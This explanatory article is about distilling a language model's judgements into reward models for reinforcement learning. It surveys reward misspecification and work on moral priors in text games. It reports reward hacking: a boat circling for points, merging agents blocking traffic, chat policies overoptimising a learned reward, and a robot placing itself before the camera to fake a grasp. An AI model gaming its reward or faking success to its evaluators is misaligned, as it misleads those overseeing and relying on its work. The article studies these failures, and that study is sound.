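# Distilling a Language Model's Common Sense into Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning

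## Reward functions, reward models and what is meant by common sense

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated kitchen or a conversation, and receives a number, the reward, for how things turn out. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the reward, but for most everyday tasks nobody knows how to write it down. In the early 2020s researchers began to get the rule from a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. They give the language model pairs of outcomes, ask which is better, and train a small, fast network on the answers. That network then supplies the reward. They hope that some of the language model's common sense carries over, so that the agent does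 something closer to what people want.

### The basic terms

A household robot has to bring a piece of fruit from the kitchen counter to a person on the sofa, and a cat is asleep on the floor in between. At each step, the robot's sensors report the situation (where the robot, the fruit and the cat are) and the robot takes an action, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. The rule that picks an action in each situation is the robot's policy. The sequence of situations and actions in one complete run is a trajectory. The reward function gives each step a number. The usual formal version of this setup is the Markov decision process, which *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount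 factor.

The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. What training maximises is the discounted total, or return:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot earns 10 for delivering the fruit and nothing for anything else. The straight path over the cat takes five steps and returns 0.9⁴ × 10, about 6.6. The path around it takes eight steps and returns 0.9⁷ × 10, about 4.8, so training will favour the policy that treads on the cat. If the designer remembers the cat and subtracts 5 for stepping on it, which happens at the third step, the return for the straight path drops to about 2.5 and training favours the path around it, with no change to the learning algorithm.

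The true reward is the one that would express everything the household wants. The designer instead used a proxy reward, the 10 points for delivery, and the trouble comes from the differences between the two.

### Where the reward comes from

The oldest source of reward is a formula written by hand. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. This works because a sensor measures the goal directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of tasks where no sensor does, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A reward for these would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often increase even when the table isn't clean.

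To solve this, they learned the reward from people's judgements. They showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers, and the agent used the network's output as its reward during training. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how anyone would write a formula for that behaviour.

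In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe a reward model that learns what to achieve, while reinforcement learning works out how. Their argument depends on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They name yes-or-no questions as an exception. Such answers contain little to inspect, so checking one may be no easier than working it out.

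A reward model can also learn from comparisons that a language model makes. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did this for a computer game by having a language model compare short captions of game events. A judgement of which of two items is better is a preference label, whether a person or a model makes it, and labels from a model are called AI feedback. The training steps after labelling can stay the same. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this use from having the language model write the reward function as program code.

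Replacing people with a language model makes labels cheap, but it also adds a step between the agent and the people it is supposed to serve. Labels from people record what they preferred, mistakes included, while the model estimates what people would prefer and can make errors that no human labeler would make.

### From comparisons to a number

A comparison only tells which of two things is better, while an agent needs a number. The standard bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards that the model gives to items a and b, then

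P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Say a is a clip of the robot walking round the cat and b a clip of it walking over the cat, and the reward model currently gives them 2 and 0. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(0) is 1, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers the detour is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

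Training the reward model means adjusting its rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y log P(a preferred to b) + (1 − y) log P(b preferred to a)]

Here y is 1 if the label favours a and 0 if it favours b. In the example, a label for the detour gives a loss of −log 0.88, about 0.13, and a label for treading on the cat gives −log 0.12, about 2.13. Training shifts the rewards in proportion to the prediction error, so the surprising label moves them much more than the expected one. If the judge calls the two equal, y is usually set to one half, which pulls the two rewards together.

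When the items are clips of behaviour, r(a) is the sum of the rewards for the steps in clip a. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the method in this form and calls it the standard framework. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that, for chat models, a whole reply usually counts as one action with one reward, and rewards are usually not discounted.

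Judges sometimes make mistakes even when the gap in reward is large, but the formula implies that these errors vanish as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random in one case out of ten, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and keeps the prediction from exceeding 0.95, however large the gap.

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' rewards. Rewards of 102 and 100 give the same 0.88 as 2 and 0, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine where zero lies. But the position of zero can affect the agent's behaviour. If 2 is added to the reward for every step in the fruit example, a robot that wanders forever collects a return of 20, while one that goes straight to the sofa and finishes collects under 15. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by normalising the learned rewards to an average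 of zero. Such choices are part of the reward, though neither the judge nor the language model makes them.

### What common sense means here

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively to pursue ordinary, practical goals. They complain that most writing about common sense describes its absence from AI systems without defining it. Researchers working on rewards use the term more loosely, for two bodies of knowledge.

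One meaning of common sense is knowledge of what usually leads to what. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) gives the example that if somebody knocks over a glass, the liquid in it will spill. Klissarov and colleagues use the example of a locked door. An agent that starts with no knowledge and finds a key has to discover by trying that the key is relevant to the door, whereas a person picks the key up straight away.

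The other kind of common sense is knowledge of what people usually object to, which includes knowing manners and customs, which things are precious to somebody, and which acts count as cruel. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) relies on the finding that language models can predict whether people would regard a short everyday scenario as right or wrong.

A robot needs to understand what leads to what and to give weight to what people value, and having only the first can be worse than having neither. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* reports an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and the domestic robot notices the family cat. The robot can work out that cats contain protein and that protein feeds children, but it gives no weight to the cat's sentimental value.

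Researchers look to language models for common sense because people have written much of it down, in stories, advice columns, manuals and complaints. Klissarov and colleagues describe the internet as a record of humanity's high-level knowledge that is too unstructured to search directly, but that language models absorb in training and make usable. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, for statements about everyday events and what comes before and after them, and collected about 6.5 million. One example, which includes both a consequence and something people mind, is that if X steals his grandfather's sword, X is punished by his grandfather.

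A standing objection is that people leave out whatever is too obvious to mention, which linguists call reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give the classic example: "people murder" appears more often in text than "people breathe". They studied models trained on captioned pictures, and estimate that only 0.1 per cent of the captions in LAION, a huge collection from the web, actually describe where one thing is relative to another. The open-source models they tested on position, counting, negation and time scored on average 54 points below people, and adding data or making the models bigger did not close the gap. Explicitly asking annotators for the missing information did help.

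This affects some rewards more than others. People rarely caption a photograph "the robot is not standing on the cat", so a model that judges images may be weak at the judgements a household robot needs. Text probably covers what people mind better, since they do write at length about things that upset them. Models are still weaker with images. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of 18 models on questions that are easy for people, the models did best on mathematics and algorithms, at 98 per cent, and worst on vision, at 83 per cent. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models.

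It is also unclear whose common sense the labels express. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, treat common sense as whatever a community believes and knows that it believes. They showed 2,046 people samples from 4,407 statements and asked whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. They asked 35 language models the same questions. A respondent's score combines how often they agree with the majority and how often they predict its view correctly. People's answers varied widely. For example, of 21 people asked whether eighty per cent of success is showing up, 12 agreed. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person, and the best scored higher than 64.5 per cent of the participants.

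Many of those models are now old, and proverbs are a harsh test because few people hold firm views about them. There would presumably be less disagreement about the cat. But the result counts against treating common sense as a single thing that a model either has or lacks. A reward model trained on one language model's labels inherits that model's version of common sense.

### Why distil the model instead of asking it

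The simplest way to use a language model's judgement would be to ask it for a reward at every step, but this would be too slow. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 480 simultaneous copies of NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. Together the copies produced roughly 30,000 steps a second, and a full training run of 2 billion steps took 19 to 20 hours. In that time, a language model on its own graphics processor labelled about 810,000 captions, equal to about 0.04 per cent of the number of steps. At that rate, labelling every step would take more than five years.

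Storing the language model's answers helps a little, because game messages repeat. Zheng and colleagues tried this with a table that returns the stored label for any caption already in it, but the table has no label for a caption that differs by even one word. A small network trained on the same labels can give a sensible reward for a new caption, and training one alongside the agent only slowed the system from about 30,000 steps per second to 26,000.

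Training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one is called distillation. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who wanted models light enough to serve many users quickly. They trained the small network on the large one's full set of probabilities, including those for wrong answers. For a picture of a BMW, the large network might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and those ratios carry information that the correct label alone does not. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained by distillation.

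Distilling a reward is a narrower task than distilling a whole language model. The small network learns one kind of judgement, usually from labels that show only which of two items is better, and outputs a single number instead of text. A narrow copy can still perform well. When West and colleagues distilled only GPT-3's everyday knowledge into a model a hundred times smaller, the small model's statements were more accurate than GPT-3's.

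A reward model is only as good as the comparisons it learned from, though, and during training the agent moves towards whatever the model scores highly, including situations unlike any the judge compared. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem with human judges in 2017. They had to keep collecting new comparisons while the agent trained, or it would exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

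## What hand-written rewards leave out (to 2022)

Agents exploited weaknesses in hand-written rewards long before researchers trained reward models, partly because most goals have too many parts to write down. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward should cover arrival time, comfort, traffic law and more. Several of these are hard to measure, and designers must decide how much each one counts. They usually settle for what they can measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes recommendation systems, which engineers train on clicks or watch time because they can't easily measure whether people are better off.

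Sometimes designers can measure exactly what they want, but the agent can't learn from that measure. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) describe the usual case, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that starts by acting at random may never succeed, in which case it has nothing to learn from. Experts then replace this reward with one that also gives credit for steps along the way, and adjust it by trial and error.

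Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the replacements look sensible at first because a designer imagines how people or machines normally behave and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But training rewards the agent for finding behaviour that scores higher than normal, and nobody checked whether the reward still tracks the goal under that behaviour.

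### Myopic agents and myopic rewards

An agent is myopic if its discount factor, γ, is so low that later rewards barely count. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 now or 10 twenty steps later. With γ at 0.8, the later reward is worth about 0.1, so the agent takes the 1. Raising γ to 0.9 solves the problem, because the later reward is then worth about 1.2 and the agent waits.

A reward function is myopic if it rewards what is immediate or easy to measure and assigns no reward to later consequences that people care about. Game scores, including NetHack's, are often myopic. Raising the discount factor γ doesn't help, because a consequence with zero reward adds nothing to the return at any value of γ.

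It can even make matters worse. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets again and again.

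The discount factor γ can determine whether the agent finishes the race. Suppose finishing gives a reward of 5 at step 20 and ends the race, while circling gives a reward of 1 every ten steps forever. With γ at 0.9, the discounted return is about 0.68 for finishing and 0.59 for circling, so the agent finishes. Raising γ to 0.99 gives later rewards more weight. The returns become about 4.1 for finishing and 9.6 for circling, so the agent circles forever.

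### Paying for progress

The boat had no reward for finishing, but an agent can also go wrong when the designer adds rewards to guide it towards a clear goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent rewarded for moving closer to the goal learned to ride in circles and collect reward indefinitely, because there was no penalty for moving away. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a football-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

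Extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal are known as shaping. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives the formula. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

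For the bicycle, the potential might rise by 1 for every metre nearer the goal. If γ is 1 for simplicity, riding a metre closer adds 1 to the reward, riding a metre away subtracts 1, and riding a full circle adds nothing overall.

The general argument is a short sum. Over a run of T steps, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted extras add up to

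γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

If the designer sets the potential of final situations to zero, only −Φ(first situation) remains. The same happens if the run never ends and γ is below 1, since γᵀ shrinks towards zero. The agent can't change where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and keeps the policies in the same order.

Wiewiora proved that, for a common family of learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the agent's initial estimates of future reward. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess about which situations are promising, and a bad guess can make learning very slow. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) still studies how shaping affects learning, in navigation tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

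By the theorem, potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot correct omissions in the designer's original reward. If the household robot's reward leaves out the cat, no potential will make the path round the cat the best one. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because a potential-based version would still have needed someone to write an underlying reward for finishing the race.

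### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

The boat and the bicycle are anecdotes. Pan and colleagues set out to measure how often such failures happen and whether better agents make them more or less likely. They used four simulations:

- In the traffic simulation, most cars follow a standard model of human driving and the agent controls the acceleration of a few others. One road has a slip road merging onto a highway, and another narrows from four lanes to two and then one.
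- In the COVID simulation, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep social-distancing rules, on a scale of five stages. The simulated population uses data from Austin, Texas, and the agent sees test results but not true infections.
- In Riverraid, an Atari game, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.
- In the glucose simulation, the agent doses a diabetic patient with insulin every five minutes, using the last four hours of readings and doses.

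For each simulation they chose a true reward, built one or more flawed proxies, trained agents on a proxy and scored them on the true reward. The nine proxies have three types of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights, such as a traffic reward that counts both journey time and acceleration but penalises acceleration too little. A proxy with the wrong ontology uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of average journey time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

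The main test was to give the agents neural networks with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces journey time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
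| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Omits political cost | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontology | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontology | Yes | No |

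The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at some network size. Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four proxies with a wrong ontology. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that leaving something out would be worse than giving it too little weight.

The merging cars are an example of an abrupt fall. The proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let their car join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks kept their car stopped on the slip road. The cars on the highway greatly outnumbered it and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But average journey time became much worse because the stopped car never arrived. Nothing in the smaller agents' behaviour suggested this would happen.

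In the COVID simulation, the larger agents imposed restrictions before hospitals showed any sign of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it could provoke unrest, which the proxy reward left out.

The experiments also varied the agents' ability in ways other than network size. Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks had not lowered the true reward under the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell.

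More capable agents didn't always do worse at the intended task. The Riverraid proxy with the shooting penalty rewarded the plane for surviving while firing as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and picked up points at checkpoints, so the game score rose too. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

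The glucose result depends on an odd choice of true reward. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and expected cost as the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient might choose the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger agents lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost went up. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulation with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. In either setup, an agent that pursues one goal can sacrifice the other, and choosing which to call the true reward is a decision about whose interests count.

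In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated, yet agents still gained proxy reward at the expense of true reward. These failures were also hard to detect. Pan and colleagues compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent and raised an alarm when they differed. On the narrowing road, one such detector gave a bad agent a higher alarm score than a good one 89 per cent of the time. In the COVID simulation, it did so only 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

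### Whether any proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could be guaranteed never to fail. Write J₁(π) for the average return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average return under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

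If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, switching from policy π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, meaning that no improvement on the proxy can lower the true return.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

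The guarantee disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, while the owner would give them 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score close to the best doesn't change this result. Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the list of policies is finite.

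The theorem applies to rewards that describe a single task. A reward for fetching fruit is also a proxy for everything else the household cares about, so it is hackable with respect to those wider values.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come across that pair. They note that a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how likely a particular proxy is to fail. They conclude that safety has to come from limiting which policies the agent can adopt or how hard it optimises, or from methods that don't optimise a reward at all.

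### What comparisons by people changed

Learning the reward from people's comparisons avoids some omissions, because nobody has to list in advance everything that matters. A judge who sees a robot step on a cat can object when it happens. The method also works for behavior that nobody could write a formula for, such as the simulated robot's backflip.

But judges can only object to what they see. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot from 2017 that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model scored this as success. The designers had replaced a hand-written proxy with another proxy, how the scene looks from one camera.

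Other failures came from the reward model rather than the view. Pan and colleagues list several, including an agent in the game Pong that kept the ball going back and forth instead of winning the point. In three Atari games, agents trained against a reward model that no longer received new labels ended with high predicted scores and low real ones. Likewise, when a language model learned to write summaries, training it too long against the learned reward produced summaries that people rated lower.

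Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced the effect with a chat model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one to stand in for the true reward. Unrestricted training on the smaller model lowered the chat model's score on the larger one from 16.4 to 9.2. Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable. They recommend training a policy with these rewards in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

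### Guarding against every plausible true reward

A designer who accepts that the proxy is wrong can still try to limit the damage without asking people or a language model for more judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy that already behaves acceptably, such as ordinary human driving. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r in the situations that arise under the base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Unlike the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this one excludes harmless misrankings and covers only cases where the designer would have been better off keeping the base policy.

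Their remedy is to maximise

proxy return − λ√χ²

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to situations and actions differ from the base policy's. To compute it, take how many times more often the new policy visits each one, average this over the new policy's own visits, and subtract 1. If the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time stopped on a slip road and the new one spends 2 per cent, χ² is about 0.01. If the new one spends half its time there, χ² is about 24. The weight λ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy times √(1 − r²), so a less trustworthy proxy keeps the agent closer to familiar behaviour.

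In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57,380, while training on the proxy with the penalty gave −1,150, a small improvement on the base policy. Training on the true reward gave −930. In the COVID simulation, the penalty also prevented the harm but achieved little of the possible improvement. The true reward was −12.3 for the base policy, −11.2 with the penalty, and −2.7 when training on the true reward.

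The penalty applies to the states the agent reaches, whereas training for chat models usually penalises unfamiliar actions. The difference matters in the glucose simulation, where giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in the actions but adds up to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the actions failed to improve on the base policy there.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further. Their agent trains against the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. They solved for this worst case exactly, which leaves a single quantity to maximise:

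rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the base policy's proxy reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting P² limits the penalty to changes in behaviour that do not contribute directly to the proxy reward.

Worst-case returns improved greatly, from about −19,600 with the earlier method to −268 in traffic, and from about −5.3 million to −63 in the COVID simulation. The true reward improved less consistently. It was higher than with the earlier method for COVID and glucose, but lower in traffic (12.7 against 16.9), in a chat model (5.4 against 8.3) and in a small tomato-watering game (4.6 against 6.3). The comparison somewhat favors the earlier method, because that method chose its settings using the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. Still, an agent that optimizes for the worst-case reward gives up some of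 the return it could have had under the likely one.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the COVID simulation, it achieved the highest true reward of any method tested, 3.7. Its worst-case return was 0.65 when only the weights on the proxy's features could vary, but fell to −0.17 when the worst case could also include political cost, which the proxy had omitted. The method handled wrong weights better than a missing feature.

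The general version does not need such a list, but it makes the agent cautious about anything new. In states the base policy never reaches, the correlation provides no information, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. An agent trained this way therefore has the same reason to avoid a clever new way of merging as to avoid blocking the slip road. Telling the two apart requires information about what people want that neither the proxy nor the base policy contains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to add this information by correcting the proxy with feedback.

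## Moral and social common sense as part of the reward (2021 to 2024)

In 2021 researchers began to look to language models for the missing information about what people want, using models that had learned to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The classifier gives each description of an action one score for being acceptable and another for being unacceptable.

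They tried it in small text worlds. In one, the agent plays a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest solution involves beating an informant and shooting the robber. In another, it plays a post-office clerk who earns reward for stamping forms and loses the reward for one form each time it stops to help somebody.

One version multiplied the task reward by the difference between the two scores. The superhero learned to behave well, but the clerk almost never helped anyone, because helping earns no task reward and multiplying zero by a score still gives zero. Another version left the reward unchanged and used the scores to re-rank the agent's options at every step. In this version, the clerk helped far more often but earned only about 40 per cent of the highest task reward.

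The classifier was crude. On average, it rated "shoot robbers" as more acceptable than unacceptable and "go north" as more unacceptable than acceptable. The superhero's behaviour also depended on how the actions were worded. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and with one set the superhero again mixed good and bad behaviour.

### An artificial conscience

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, moved to 25 full-sized text adventures, most of them from the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "open window". Over six months, annotators read more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked every harmful or helpful act with a severity from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. The games' own scores were a poor moral guide, since 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs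 were immoral.

The main agents never saw these labels, which served only to measure their behaviour. Their moral knowledge came from RoBERTa, a language model that had trained on everyday scenarios labelled as right or wrong. It read each possible action as a short sentence beginning with "I" and gave it an immorality score m(a). The agent already had an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and the conscience adjusted it:

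Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if m(a) > 0.39, and Q(s, a) otherwise

Subtracting 10 in effect bans the action. For comparison, they also left Q unchanged and subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent did something immoral. They ran both versions with RoBERTa's judgements and with the annotators' labels.

| Agent | Immorality per run | Share of available score |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
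| Ban, RoBERTa's judgements | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, RoBERTa's judgements | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban, annotators' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward penalty, annotators' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Human walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The ban based on RoBERTa's judgements cut immorality by 39 per cent with almost no loss in score. (The paper's text also gives 64 per cent, which doesn't match its tables.) About half of that drop came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. In the other 23, immorality fell by about a quarter.

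The agents probably gave up few points by behaving well because they made little progress in the games. They earned less than 4 per cent of the available score, while the walkthroughs, which avoid most unnecessary harm, still reached an immorality of 14.12. An agent that got further would meet conflicts between morals and points that these agents never reached.

With accurate labels, the ban worked much better than the penalty. An agent will accept a penalty of 0.5 if the puzzle is worth more, and it has to do the harmful thing before it learns about the penalty. The ban applies from the first step of training. However, RoBERTa judges only the wording of an action, before the agent takes it, so the ban can't take consequences into account as a reward given afterwards can.

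### Restricting the choices

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied the moral judgement earlier, to the list of actions the agent chooses from. A typical text adventure allows around 10¹⁴ possible commands at each step, so a small language model first proposes a few plausible ones. They trained this generator on transcripts of other games and consulted Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters that had learned from 1.7 million moral judgements. Delphi estimated the probability that each action in the transcripts was bad, and the training loss became

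loss = λ × (1 − P(bad)) × ordinary loss

where λ is a constant. An action that Delphi considers 90 per cent likely to be bad therefore counts for a tenth as much as a harmless one, and the generator learns to propose such actions less often. It has 117 million parameters, about a hundredth of Delphi's number. This is distillation, but into the agent's options and not into its reward.

The paper's agent, GALAD, had a harm score of 1.26 and earned 3.76 per cent of the available score. In the same tests, the Jiminy Cricket ban had a harm score of 1.48 and earned 3.39 per cent. GALAD's harm score was therefore 15 per cent lower. The paper's headline figure of 25 per cent is the reduction in harm per percentage point of score.

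Adding a reward penalty to GALAD raised harm to 1.53 and lowered the score to 2.45 per cent. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that it is easier to teach an agent what not to consider than to make it balance two goals during training. When they reversed Delphi's preferences so that the generator favoured bad actions, harm rose to 2.2 and the score fell to 3.49 per cent, so behaving badly didn't improve the score in these games either.

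These harm scores leave out severity because people disagreed about it. Crowd workers looked at 210 of the annotated situations in context and agreed with the original label on whether the act was good or bad 67 per cent of the time. They agreed with the full label, which includes whom the act affected and how severely, only 24 per cent of the time, so the true reward in these experiments is itself open to dispute.

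Good behaviour lowered scores more clearly for agents that got further into their games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a later collection of text games with moral labels. An agent trained only for points earned 29.7 per cent of the points and committed 62 per cent more violations than an agent choosing at random. An agent trained with a conscience like Jiminy Cricket's earned 27.7 per cent and committed 6 per cent more violations than the random agent.

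Their own method needs no retraining. It mixes the finished agent's action probabilities with those of a classifier for one kind of harm, such as killing or deception. An equal mix brought violations down to the random agent's level but nearly halved the points, to 15.6 per cent. Using only the classifier for killing cut killing to half the random level, but agents that used only one classifier earned on average 11.9 per cent of the points, no better than choosing at random. Overall, applying the conscience during training gave a better trade-off between points and violations, though the newer method lets a designer decide after training which harm matters most.

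### Ten vases or one person

Jiminy Cricket and GALAD relied on models with special moral training. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) instead used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and put its answers directly into the reward. The agent moves around a small grid, picks up a key and earns 100 for reaching the exit. Whenever the agent encounters another item, GPT-3.5 plays a socially and morally aware person and scores the consequence from −10 to 10, giving −3 for breaking a vase, for example.

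The agent also checks the scores of neighbouring squares before it moves, and 30 per cent of the time it avoids a square that scores −3. In a world with a vase on the shortest route, an agent with ordinary training broke the vase 215 times in 300 test runs, while Wang's agent never broke it.

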